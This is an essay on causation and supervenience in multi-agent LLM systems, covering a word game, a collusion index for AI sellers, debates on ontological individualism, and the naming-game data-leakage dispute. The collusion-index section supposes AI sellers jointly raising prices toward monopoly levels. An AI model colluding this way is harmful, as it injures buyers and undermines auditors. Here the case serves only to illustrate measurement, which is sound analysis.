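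Blanchard objects that the revision counts too many things as causes, because it treats a whole as causing effects that only some of its parts cause. Suppose a monitor sends an alert whenever agent 3 says A. Changing M from 0 to 1 makes agent 3 say A, which triggers the alert. M would therefore count as a cause of the alert, although the monitor responds to only one of the ten agents. Blanchard finds that two other repairs to interventionism also exclude too many causes or include too many, and considers the problem open.

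Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that a property causes an effect if the effect would occur with the property and wouldn't occur without it. They then ask whether the effect depends on how the property is realised. With everything visible, any six agents saying A would have led to unanimous A in the next round, so the majority made the difference rather than the exact pattern of choices. Here the higher-level cause excludes its realiser, the reverse of what Kim concluded. This notion of difference-making is stricter than the interventionist one, on which the choices are still causes because some changes to them would alter the result.

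The monitor fails the check. At M = 0.6, the alert depends on whether agent 3 is one of the six.

In the ring, where agents see only their neighbours, M cannot serve as a cause of its own later value, because the same share can have different consequences. If six agents say A and stand together, M stays at 0.6, but if the order round the ring is A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, A, A, M rises by a tenth each round until it reaches 1. An explanation therefore has to cite the pattern. So whether M can serve as a cause of its own later value depends on S.

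In an ordinary causal graph, once one knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects should give further information about it. This assumption fails when a graph includes both M and the choices of the same round. They are perfectly correlated, so the graph needs a causal arrow between them, even though their relation is only arithmetic. Stern and Eva solve this by letting an arrow stand for either causation or supervenience. The important similarity is that a surface's subatomic structure accounts for any correlation between its colour and its electrical conductivity, just as a common cause accounts for the correlation between its effects.

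Alexander Gebharter used graphs of this kind to defend Kim. Once the graph contains the first-round choices, M in round 1 provides no further information about round 2, so an arrow from M would be superfluous. Stern and Eva reply that this relies on contentious assumptions about which variables belong in one graph and what a missing arrow shows about causes. Their reply seems right for the word game. M adds nothing to a complete list of choices, but when everything is visible, a graph with M in place of the list predicts the next share just as well. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, have since offered what they regard as the strongest interventionist version of the argument, along with a possible way out.

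### Why the argument leaves S alone

S passed the test of separate manipulation that M failed. S doesn't supervene on the choices, so the exclusion argument doesn't apply to it.

The argument even relies on S. Its second step, that the first-round choices are enough to cause the next ones, is true only under a given rule. When six neighbours in a ring choose A in the first round, the rule determines whether M stays the same or goes to 1, so the first-round choices can't be enough by themselves.

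S affects M through the last round's choices. Those choices fix M whatever the rule was, but S is still a cause of M, because a cause can act through intermediate steps. Flipping a switch causes a bulb to light even though the current in the filament is enough to light it.

When the agents themselves enforce a ban on saying B, the ban supervenes on their penalties. This makes it more open to the question raised about M, of what it causes that the penalties don't. List and Menzies' check suggests an answer. If the agents avoid B however the penalties are distributed, it is reasonable to cite the ban. If they avoid it only when one particular agent does the punishing, that agent's penalties are the better explanation.

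### When a group can count as one cause

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a formal test for replacing several agents with a single unit. They start with a detailed causal model of the separate agents and a simpler one that has the unit instead. A mapping τ turns detailed values into simple ones, and a mapping ω translates interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

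P(τ(V) after y in the detailed model) = P(V* after ω(y) in the simple model),

where V and V* are the variables of the two models. Summarising the result of a detailed change must give the same probabilities as making the translated change in the simple model.

Replacing the ten choices with M passes this test when every agent sees everything, because the next share then depends only on the current share. It fails in the ring, where M = 0.6 can lead to a next share of either 0.6 or 0.7.

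To count as a collective agent, the unit must also respond to its circumstances in whatever way best serves some goal. One of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples is an actor-critic system, a learning algorithm with two parts. The critic tries to predict the reward from each action, and the actor picks the action with the best prediction. Neither part has reward as its objective, yet a model with one agent that maximises reward passes the test. If the environment changes, the critic's predictions change and the actor does what a reward-maximiser would do.

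The voting rule can determine whether a group's choices can be predicted by treating it as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as a single agent, using identical populations under three voting rules. Under median voting, their error was 89% smaller than that of a baseline that always predicted the result from before the change. Under a mechanism that uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, it was 95% smaller, but this was almost guaranteed, because the mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has the same form as the utility assumed for a country. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% larger than the baseline's. Some of that failure is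 probably noise, because the model predicted one pollution level for each country while the actual level varied with the draw.

Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily count as a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model leaves out this result, which the pair can reach, so it fails the test. It would pass if each agent correctly assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt.

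Complete agreement does not show that a group is an agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the parts' ways of choosing never adjust to changes elsewhere in the model, the whole can be an agent only in a trivial sense. One condition is that the simple model keeps all the information on which the unit's behaviour depends. The ten agents in the word game have fixed ways of choosing. They would keep following the majority even if a programmer began to reward them for disagreeing, so their unanimity is not evidence that the group has agreement as a goal.

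## Does global supervenience justify crediting both agents and setting?

When all ten agents in the word game can see everything, they agree because they follow majorities and because their choices are visible. The agents and the setting therefore both contribute to the outcome, but this doesn't follow from the fact that together they fix it. That fact means only that no two runs alike in both agents and setting can end differently, which would be just as true if the setting had contributed nothing.

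Supervenience can support the weaker claim that the setting isn't redundant, but only if the agents' features don't fix the outcome by themselves. Whether they do depends on which features we count as the agents' own.

### Local and global supervenience

Local supervenience compares individual things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a weak and a strong version with the help of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. For two sets of properties, A and B:

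- A weakly supervenes on B if, within any one world, two individuals that are alike in every B-property are also alike in every A-property.
- A strongly supervenes on B if the same is true of any two individuals, whether they are in one world or in different worlds.

Suppose the word game lasts one round. Two agents that say the same word in the same run are either both in the majority or both outside it. But agent 3 may say A in one run where seven others say it, and be in the majority, and say A in another run where only two others do, and be outside it. Belonging to the majority therefore supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on the word an agent says.

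A globally supervenes on B if any two worlds with the same overall distribution of B-properties also have the same overall distribution of A-properties. For example, belonging to the majority globally supervenes on what each agent said, because a full list of who said what determines who is in the majority. Global supervenience therefore allows one agent's A-properties to depend on what the other agents are like.

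To use the global version here, we can treat each run as a small world that consists of a value for every variable on our list. An outcome Y then supervenes on a base B if, for any two possible runs r1 and r2,

if B(r1) = B(r2), then Y(r1) = Y(r2).

This is a simplification, because a run includes only what somebody thought worth listing, while a real possible world would include everything, even the programmer's reasons and the power station.

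It also leaves open which runs are possible. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains, a supervenience claim is never just about things that happen to go together at some time and place, but there are natural restrictions on the worlds it covers. Here it should cover every combination of values that an experimenter could set up. Suppose a laboratory has run one model only with full visibility and another only with none. In its records, anything that supervenes on the model and the visibility also supervenes on the model alone, since each model was run at only one level of visibility. After a single run of the first model with no visibility, this might no longer be true.

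Philosophers have developed three more precise versions of global supervenience, which differ in how the individuals in one world must match up with those in another. Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, argues that none of the three is adequate. The choice among them doesn't matter for aggregate outcomes, because the three versions can give different results only when some members of a world have an A-property and others lack it, and M = 0.6 is a property of the whole run.

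### Three results

The definition has some simple consequences for the question of credit.

**Result 1.** If an outcome supervenes on a base, it supervenes on any larger base.

*Proof.* Let Y supervene on B, and let C contain everything in B and more. Two runs that are alike in C are alike in B, so they are alike in Y.

This is why a round's ten choices still fix M when S, or even the colour of the server's casing, is added to them. Agents and setting together can therefore fix an outcome even if one of them contributes nothing. For example, if the harness replaced every reply with A before counting, the recorded share would be 1 whatever the agents wrote, and it would still supervene on agents and setting together.

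An obvious remedy is to use a minimal base, meaning one on which the outcome supervenes but would no longer supervene if any item were removed. This excludes the colour of the casing and keeps the ten choices. But an outcome can have several minimal bases. If we consider only runs in which everybody sees everything, and only the rounds after the group has settled, all ten agents say the same word, so any one agent's choice is enough to fix M. There are then ten minimal bases, each containing one agent's choice, and nobody would want to give the whole credit to agent 3 and then the whole credit to agent 7.

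**Result 2.** If an outcome supervenes on agents and setting together, but not on the agents alone, then there are two possible runs that are alike in agents but differ in both setting and outcome.

*Proof.* Since Y doesn't supervene on the agents alone, there are two runs that are alike in agents but differ in Y. If these runs were also alike in setting, they would be alike in the whole base and therefore in Y. They differ in Y, so they differ in setting.

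Suppose the agents' part of the base consists of their rule for choosing and their first-round choices. The two runs that open with six neighbours saying A match in this part but differ in outcome, since M stays at 0.6 in the ring and goes to 1 under full visibility. The outcome therefore doesn't supervene on the agents' part alone, so the setting, S, isn't redundant. The same proof works with "agents" and "setting" exchanged. When the outcome supervenes on the two together but on neither alone, neither is redundant, and this is the most support supervenience can give for crediting both.

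Neither of these results shows that the setting made a difference in the actual run or that the outcome causally depends on the setting.

One counterexample is enough to prove each half. For the first, suppose that all ten agents actually opened with A, so that M would have been 1 under either rule. S is still not redundant, because of the two possible runs that open with six As, but neither of those runs happened.

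For the second half, suppose the harness writes the ten choices to a log file without error after every round. M then supervenes on the contents of the log. But the log came later, so it can't have caused M, and M doesn't consist in it either. Similarly, the share of agents saying A supervenes on the share saying B, because the two add up to one, but neither causes the other.

Jaegwon Kim complained that global supervenience was too weak to be an interesting kind of dependence. Paull and Sider (1992) replied in *In Defense of Global Supervenience* that his arguments were unsound. Whoever is right about Kim's own topic, the mind and the body, the log file remains a difficulty for anyone who wants to infer an explanation from a supervenience claim. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers now widely agree that supervenience doesn't fully capture the kind of determination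 they care about. Epstein (2014), in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, compares supervenience relations to X-ray or MRI machines, which help diagnose whether one set of facts is built out of another but are not the building relation itself.

The diagnosis can also miss a real cause, as it misses S once the last round's choices are in the base.

### A collusion index

Prices give a more practical example. Suppose several AI sellers offer the same product, and an auditor wants to know how far they have raised the price above the competitive level. One measure is a collusion index:

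index = (p − pN) / (pM − pN)

Here p is the average price, pN is the price competition would produce, and pM is the price a monopolist would choose. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

Suppose each unit costs c to supply and buyers take 6 − p units at price p. A seller that charges more than c can lose all its customers to a slightly cheaper rival, so competition drives the price down to pN = c. A monopolist would maximise its profit, (p − c)(6 − p), which is zero at p = c and p = 6 and greatest halfway between them, so the monopoly price is pM = (c + 6)/2. Suppose all the sellers post a price of 3.

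| | Unit cost 2 | Unit cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, p | 3 | 3 |
| Competitive price, pN | 2 | 3 |
| Monopoly price, pM | 4 | 4.5 |
| Collusion index | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0/1.5 = 0 |

The sellers do the same thing in both columns, and the average price is the same because it consists only in the posted prices. But the index falls from 0.5 to 0. It supervenes on the prices and the unit cost together but not on the prices alone, so the cost isn't redundant.

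This dependence on cost is constitutive, not causal. If the cost changes while the prices stay the same, the index changes at once, without anything having to happen to the sellers first. Similarly, *Are There Really Social Causes?* observes that a dollar bill could stop being a dollar without any change in the piece of paper, because whether it is a dollar depends on social facts outside it.

The cost can also affect the index causally, since sellers that learn of a higher cost may charge more. Suppose the cost rises from 2 to 3 and the sellers respond by raising the price to 3.5. The index then falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If the sellers had not responded, it would have fallen to 0. A report that the sellers had become "less collusive" could easily mislead readers, because the sellers in fact raised their price. The index supervenes on price and cost whether or not the sellers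 respond, so we can't tell from this supervenience whether they did.

The cost doesn't matter in every run either. Suppose the auditor flags any market whose index is above 0.25, and the cost is either 2 or 3. A price of 3 leads to a flag only at the lower cost, so the flag doesn't supervene on price alone. But if the sellers posted 4, the index would be 1 at the lower cost and 0.67 at the higher one. The auditor would flag the market either way, so it would be a mistake to attribute this flag to the cost.

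### Do social facts supervene on individuals?

Philosophers of social science have had much the same argument about human societies. Most accept ontological individualism, the view that facts about individual people fully determine the social facts. This differs from explanatory individualism, which requires explanations of social facts to cite individuals. Someone can accept ontological individualism and still think that the best explanation of a recession mentions interest rates.

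In 1984 Gregory Currie formulated ontological individualism in terms of global supervenience, writing that "it is the totality of individual facts which determines the totality of social facts" (quoted in Guala 2022, *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*). Currie knew that the local version would fail. If Smith raises an arm because he wants to vote, that is an individual fact about Smith, but it amounts to voting only in a certain social setting. Being Prime Minister also depends on what other people think and do. The global version handles such cases by including the individual facts about everyone in the base.

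Epstein (2007), in *Ontological individualism reconsidered*, argues that even a particularly weak global version is false, because social facts often depend on ordinary physical things that are not properties of persons. Without cellos there would be no cellists, whatever people thought or did. George W. Bush's victory in 2000 depended in part on incompletely punched ballot cards that the machines in Florida didn't count. Adding cellos and ballot cards to the base would reduce the thesis to the claim that social facts depend on physical facts, which is no longer a claim about individuals.

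In his 2011 paper on agent-based models, Epstein traces the popularity of individualism to two fallacies. One, the locality fallacy, is to assume that a property of something depends only on what is going on in and around that thing. His main example is a group of first-year students whose average age changes while they sit in a lecture hall. At one o'clock one student's parents re-enrol him and the average drops to 18, and at three the trustees dissolve the college, so the class no longer exists and has no average age. Some social outcomes are local, such as who sits where in an auditorium, which depends only on the people in the auditorium.

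The levels fallacy is to assume that social things are made up only of people. A bakery needs bakers, but its ovens, flour and butter are also plausibly parts of it. An insurance company's liability after a hurricane depends partly on how many buildings the hurricane damaged.

The two kinds of example count against different claims. The student example shows that the average age of a class doesn't supervene locally on its members. But parents and trustees are people too, so a global individualist can include most of what they do in the supervenience base. Only the examples of the ovens, the ballot cards and the hurricane count against the global claim. Among AI sellers, removing a seller from the market's list is like withdrawing a student, and the unit cost is more like the hurricane, at least if it is just a number in the program that runs the market.

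### Guala's reply

Guala grants Epstein's strict definition of individualism but thinks it applies to fewer properties than Epstein supposes. Scientists care about projectible properties, those that support prediction and explanation across many cases. On Guala's view, individualists need only hold that individuals realise these properties, and needn't account for every fact that happens to involve society.

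Guala borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Shapiro. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one both pull corks because they are rigid, so the choice of metal is irrelevant to how they work. Guala treats Epstein's example of a struggling coffee chain in the same way. A power surge ruins the chain's refrigerators overnight, and the company becomes insolvent while its owners, staff and accountants are asleep, so a social fact seems to change without any change in individuals. But refrigerators are not part of economic theory, and the surge matters to an economist only because it alters revenues and costs. The company's ability to create value is what ultimately counts, and standard economics treats that ability as a matter of individuals.

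In this reply, Guala tries only to show that individualism is harder to refute than its critics think, not to prove it. To refute it, the critics would have to find a projectible property whose explanatory power comes from something other than individuals. Guala considers actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats microbes and railways as participants in social processes alongside people, but notes that its proponents don't aim at causal generalisations.

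The collusion index looks like a better candidate. Suppose a new seller enters each of the markets in the table and undercuts the others by charging 2.90. At a cost of 2 it earns 0.90 on every unit, while at a cost of 3 it loses 0.10. Undercutting is therefore attractive in the first market but not in the second, although the average price is 3 in both. Unlike the average price, the index distinguishes the two markets, because it takes account of cost. An individualist could answer that costs reflect what workers and suppliers are willing to accept. That may save individualism about human economies, but it doesn't support crediting the outcome to these sellers alone.

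Individualism is a universal claim, so one genuine counterexample is enough to refute it, and some of Epstein's seem genuine. But they don't show that the missing factor caused anything, or that a science of society would need to mention it. *Supervenience and the social* (2015) accepts Epstein's case as a point about supervenience in the technical sense, but doubts that much follows for sociologists who trace outcomes to what people do. This seems right about their research, since one can study how actions add up to an outcome without claiming that actions are all there is to it. Epstein's examples are a more serious problem for anyone who argues that the agents deserve all the credit because they fix the outcome, since that argument needs the supervenience claim.

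Guala establishes that a list of odd social facts won't refute a thesis about scientific properties. As Guala accepts, whether that thesis is true then depends on what successful social science requires. The debate continues, and *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) offers two further responses to the problem of physical factors.

### Are the rules in the base or held fixed?

A test for supervenience can either let the rules vary from run to run and include them in the base, or hold them fixed in every run under consideration, as physicists usually do with the laws of nature. For example, the electrical conductivity of a metal supervenes on its thermal conductivity because a law connects the two. This claim covers only worlds where the law is true, so the law is not listed as part of the base.

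The choice can reverse the conclusion about the setting. If the unit cost is 2 in every run, the index is always (p − 2)/2, so the price alone determines it and the cost drops out of the base. The baseball example in *Supervenience and the social* is similar. Players could throw, swing and run in exactly the same way under two rules about ties between the runner and the defence, and a hit that scores two runs under one rule could be the final out under the other. If we consider only games played under the present rule, that rule will never seem to matter.

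The word game is an extreme case if every run has full visibility. Every run then ends in agreement, and because no two runs differ in whether the agents agree, agreement supervenes on anything, including the colour of the casing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with the property of being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo. Nothing can have this property, so no two things differ in it, and it supervenes on being dusty. Holding visibility fixed leaves out the runs that could have shown its importance, so it doesn't show that visibility is unimportant.

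A dispute between Epstein and Jonathan Schaffer suggests that the rules should not always go in the base. The can outside Epstein's apartment is a recycling bin partly because it is large and blue, and partly because his community accepts a rule that large blue cans are for recycling. Epstein says that the can's size and colour "ground" its being a recycling bin, while the community's acceptance "anchors" the rule. Schaffer thinks that anchoring is a kind of grounding, so both sorts of fact belong in the base.

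Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, defends the distinction with the example of war criminals. Treaties, court decisions and customs set up the category, but we can also apply it to Genghis Khan and to imaginary worlds where nobody ever wrote a Geneva Convention. People who commit certain atrocities in those worlds are war criminals even though nothing there set up the category. The facts that set it up therefore can't be part of what makes someone a war criminal there. Schaffer accepts that the category applies to such worlds but offers two ways to avoid Epstein's conclusion. The treaties and customs may only explain what the English words mean, or being a war criminal may involve a hidden relation to something outside the imagined world.

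We needn't settle this to see how it helps with the index. Even if economists had defined collusion differently, or never defined it, sellers that charge 3 at a cost of 2 would still have an index of 0.5 by our formula. It makes sense to hold the formula fixed, because changing it would only change the question. The unit cost, by contrast, could have been 3 without changing the question, so it belongs in the base.

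Whether a rule can be held fixed depends on the question. A reporter who wants to know why Boston lost can hold the rules of baseball fixed, but a committee considering changing them can't, because it wants to know what would happen under another rule.

### How much of the agents' history is in the base?

Epstein's 2014 paper explains global supervenience of the social on the individual as the claim that individual properties, "present and historical", fix social properties. Including history makes the claim easier to satisfy and can make the setting look redundant.

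In the earlier example of the ring in which six neighbours open with A, if the agents' part of the base includes only their rule for choosing and their first-round choices, it doesn't fix the final share, because that also depends on who sees whom. If it includes every choice in every round, it fixes the final share without S. But the course of events is the same in both descriptions, and S isn't needed in the second because the later choices already reflect its effects.

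A full record of posted prices doesn't determine the collusion index, since the sellers could post 3 throughout whether the cost is 2 or 3. But suppose the harness also writes each seller's profits into that seller's memory. At a price of 3 the buyers take three units, so the sellers' joint profit is 3 if the cost is 2 and nothing if the cost is 3. Anyone who knows the demand could then work out the cost from the sellers' memories, and the index would supervene on the agents alone. The cost would still matter, because the memories would carry a trace of it, much as the log file carries a trace of the choices.

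Relations between agents raise a similar question. Many individualists say that society depends on individuals and their interactions. Epstein points out that some relations add nothing to a base. If Bob is 6 feet tall and Carol is 5 foot 8, their heights already determine that Bob is four inches taller. In the word game, two agents saying the same word is a relation of this kind. Agent 3 seeing agent 4's choices is not, because it depends on the harness and not on what the two agents are like. If one counts "sees the choices of" as a relation between agents and puts it in the agents' part of the base, that part now includes S.

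We have to limit which properties of the agents we include in the base. Epstein's example of one to exclude is being such that Spain is close to default, which everybody has whenever Spain is close to default. A seller has the equally contrived property of being in a market where the unit cost is 3. If the base included properties like these, the agents' properties would fix every outcome, but only because a description of the agents would then include a description of everything else.

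To find out whether the setting mattered, we should include in the agents' part of the base only what was in place before the setting could affect it, such as the weights, the instructions and perhaps the opening choices. This restriction depends on the question being asked, not on what agents are. Someone who wants to know what the final share consists in should also include the last round's choices, and S will then have no further role.

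### When chance plays a part

So far the base has always determined a single outcome. But the output of real models is often partly random, so two runs with the same leaning and the same visibility may end on different words. In that case, M in a particular run does not supervene on T and S.

The usual remedy is to let probabilities, rather than outcomes, supervene on the base. Any two set-ups that are alike in the base must then give the same probability to every possible outcome. The proofs above still hold with "set-up" in place of "run", because they assumed nothing about what kind of thing Y was.

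At T = 0.6, for instance, a run has a 79% chance of ending with all ten agents on A when everybody sees everything. When nobody sees anything, the chance that all ten say A in a given round is about 0.6%. So T alone doesn't fix the probabilities, and S isn't redundant. The whole distribution matters here, not just its average, which doesn't depend on S at T = 0.5.

To tell whether the setting made a difference in one particular run, one would have to add the random draws to the base, because the probabilities alone are not enough. Suppose each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 in every round and, when it can't see past choices, says A if the number is below 0.6. In the actual run, every agent could see all past choices, A had the first majority, and all ten agents said A in round 2. If they had not been able to see past choices, each would have gone by its own round 2 draw. If all ten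 of those draws happened to be below 0.6, which is unlikely, the agents would have said A anyway, and visibility made no difference to the share saying A in that round. An experimenter who has saved the draws can check this by replaying the round under the other rule. If a model's draws can't be saved or repeated, the experimenter can test only the probabilities.

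## Is training data a constraint on the agents or a part of them?

In the word game, T (the leaning that training gave the agents) is in place before the run, like the visibility rule S. But T is also a feature of the agents, because it depends on their weights. Training data, the text a model learned from, is harder to classify because it exists before the agents and outside them, but affects the outcome during a run only through their weights.

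This question matters in a dispute about a naming game run by Flint Ashery and colleagues. They attribute the agents' agreement to interaction, while their critics suspect that the models had learned from research on such games and were reproducing its results.

### From data to weights to choices

Let D be the training data and W the weights. In a causal graph, arrows run from D to W, from W to the choices, and from earlier choices to later ones. If the data reach the agents by no other path, and everything else stays the same, then

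P(M | W, S, D) = P(M | W, S).

Once we know the weights (W) and the visibility rule, learning what the training data (D) were doesn't change the probability of any value of M. Philosophers say that W "screens off" D from M. If two collections of text happened to produce identical weights, the resulting populations would have the same probability of each value of M under the same visibility rule. This would fail if the agents could search the web during the run and find some of the same documents.

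The training data D is still a cause of M, even though the weights W screen it off. If a developer removed half the documents and trained the model again, the weights could change, and so could M. It is only while W stays fixed that changing D makes no difference to M, just as changing S makes no difference to M while the last round's choices stay fixed.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* shortens the chain further by replacing the live models with tables of their likely replies to every possible memory. With two words to choose from, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. Simulations that used only these tables closely matched runs with live models, so for this game the table screens off the weights almost completely.

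But the table doesn't show which documents were responsible for any of its entries. The learning algorithm and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) also shaped them. So evidence that the weights affected an outcome isn't evidence that any particular text did.

### Agreement without influence

Copies of a model share the same training, so they can agree without influencing one another. Suppose a laboratory has two models, one with T = 0.9 and the other with T = 0.1. It picks one at random and runs ten copies that can't see one another's choices. All ten will say the same word in about 35% of first rounds, compared with 0.2% if T were 0.5.

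Someone who doesn't know which model the laboratory picked can also use one agent's choice to predict another's. Learning that agent 3 says A raises the probability that agent 7 says A from 50% to 82%. But forcing agent 3 to say A would not affect agent 7. Like the barometer and the storm, the two choices have a common cause, in this case the model's training. Once we know which model is running, agent 3's choice doesn't help us predict agent 7's.

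Flint Ashery and colleagues found a real case of a strong shared leaning. When they offered agents the whole alphabet, individual agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose the letter A, and so did the populations. The agents in the populations did interact, but one could predict the winning letter without studying their interaction.

### A constraint inside the agents

The weights have two features of a causal constraint, since they stay fixed for the whole run and shape what the agents say without prompting them to speak. They are a separate variable from the agents' choices, though not external to the agents. Being separate in this way was enough to make agent 3's standing instruction a constraint.

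It is less obvious that the weights limit the outcome. A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The standard formula for converting the scores into probabilities is

P(i) = exp(wᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ/t),

where wᵢ is the score of word i and t is the temperature, a number in the harness that controls how random the output is. No finite score gives a probability of zero, so training seldom rules a word out. But it can make a word very unlikely. If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, an agent choosing between them says A 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98% of the time at 0.5. Training is therefore usually what Ross calls a strong constraint rather than an extreme one. The example also shows that T depends partly on the temperature, which is a feature of the setting.

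Excluding an option entirely usually takes an additional rule. In the naming game, the weights determined how the tokens ranked, and the program sampled only from the ten highest-scoring ones.

Dretske's circuit suggests that the training data are an earlier cause of one of the agents' parts, the weights, rather than a part themselves. Training is like the electrician's work, and the weights are like the wire the electrician left in place. The weights are an agent-level feature that constrains M, and the data constrain M through the weights.

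### The naming-game experiment

The experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Its prompt described a 100-round game between two players, in which each player would gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of 200 rather than the usual 24 also reached agreement, as did populations that could choose from 26 letters rather than ten.

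The games with two names, Q and M, turned out differently for each of the four models, although none had a detectable preference when its memory was empty. The table also shows how many committed agents it took to overturn an established name.

| Model | Single agents choosing M with an empty memory | Runs ending on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
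|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The zero means the Llama 3.1 population abandoned Q without any committed agents. The evidence of collective bias is weakest for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

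Llama 3.1's early choices show how the bias developed. After a match, its agents repeated the successful name 99% of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97% of the time. But they treated the names differently. An agent that had failed with M, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85% of the time, whereas with the names reversed, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the probability of choosing M in the third interaction was 56%, and further interaction turned this modest advantage into agreement on M in all 40 runs.

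The experimenters also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning, using two random strings as names. It was almost exactly neutral at first, but after one interaction it favoured one of the strings by 63% to 37%. They conclude that fine-tuning can't be held responsible for the collective bias. Fine-tuning may still have contributed to the agreement. After a match, the model without fine-tuning repeated one string 69% of the time and the other 47%, while the fine-tuned model did so 99% of the time. The tests also used different names, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

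### A line of code and a library of papers

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) offer two other explanations of the agreement: a rule in the experiment's code and the training data.

The rule comes from the theoretical naming game, in which each simulated agent keeps a list of names. If the name the speaker says is already on the listener's list, both agents delete every other name. Otherwise, the listener adds the new name. Barrie and Törnberg say that the experiment's code contains this pruning rule, which makes further matches on the same name more likely. They therefore regard it as trivial that the model then picks that name.

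Their other explanation is data leakage, which happens when a test includes material the model was trained on. The models' training data probably included research on coordination games, so the agents may have been reproducing its findings. Barrie and Törnberg call this "observationally equivalent" to spontaneous agreement, meaning that both explanations predict the behaviour the experimenters saw.

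To test models' knowledge of the game, the researchers showed its rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked the classifications. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted global convergence, though less reliably.

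This is good evidence that the knowledge was available to the models, but weaker evidence that agents used it during play, since a model is prompted to bring up social theory when the question is about it. The list of models also overlaps only partly with the original four. It includes Llama 3 70B and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 2 or Llama 3.1.

The two explanations require different tests. One can test whether the coded rule matters by removing it and keeping the same models. Testing whether the data matter requires changing what the models learned while keeping the code. The explanations also compete to some extent, because if the code were enough to produce agreement, the models would agree whether or not they had learned about coordination games.

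### What pruning can explain

The published description of the experiment mentions pruning only in the theoretical game, and has the LLM agents choose from the full pool of names, with their recent interactions in the prompt. But Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, don't deny that the code prunes. They defend pruning as a standard part of naming games. They also argue that it doesn't make agreement across the whole population trivial, because agents that have just agreed on a name soon meet others that have agreed on a different one, and sticking to the first success can then delay wider agreement.

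Their strongest point about the rule is that pruning treats all names alike, so it can't explain why M beats Q. The theoretical game reaches agreement through pruning, but without any bias it is no more likely to settle on one name than another.

Two later experiments help to separate the effects of the code from those of the models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, each agent's memory adds the latest interaction and, once full, drops the oldest. Nearly all the populations still reached agreement even though the program doesn't prune anything after a match, so pruning isn't necessary for agreement.

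De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept pruning in the code but let a model decide when it applied. Each of 150 agents had a list of names. When a speaker proposed a name, the listener replied yes or no. After a yes, both agents deleted every other name. After a no, the listener added the name if it wasn't already on the list. Two rates describe how a model behaves as a listener:

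- π is the chance that it replies yes when the name is already on its list.
- φ is the chance that it replies yes when the name is new to it.

The theoretical game has π = 1 and φ = 0. De Nobili and colleagues calculate that a population with two competing names tends towards agreement when 3π − 2φ > 1. If listeners always replied yes, π and φ would both be 1, so 3π − 2φ would equal 1 and the population would have no systematic tendency to agree, although it could still reach agreement by chance.

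The three models behaved quite differently under the same coded rule. Mistral 7B was close to the theoretical game. Llama 3.1 8B, at the highest temperature, initially accepted about half of the names new to it. Phi-3 14B often rejected names it already had, and at the lowest temperature its population still had about seven names after 90,000 interactions. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee quick agreement without a suitable model.

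The wording of the prompt may explain some of the differences. The question was whether to add the proposed name to the list, and "no" is a sensible answer if the name is already there. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, and they didn't test them systematically.

### The reply on data leakage

Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the models' answers to Barrie and Törnberg describe a game for two players, not a population. GPT-4.1, for example, predicted that both players would "lock in" to their first successful choice. Suppose agents 1 and 2 first match on A, while agents 3 and 4 first match on B. If all four locked in, they would never agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked several models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a population, and the models always answered that it was a single player.

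So the agents probably weren't acting out a known result about populations. The reply goes further, taking the two-player answers as a strong sign that the models weren't relying on prior information, because most research on naming games concerns large populations. That doesn't follow, since a model could have learned to repeat a success from research on two-player games. Flint Ashery and colleagues say such knowledge wouldn't be a problem, because repeating a success is a natural inference from the prompt.

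The experiments with committed minorities also rule out a fixed script. If the models were following a script that ended on a particular name, a few committed agents couldn't make the population change it. But the experiments are compatible with a learned habit of switching after a mismatch, which would help a committed minority succeed.

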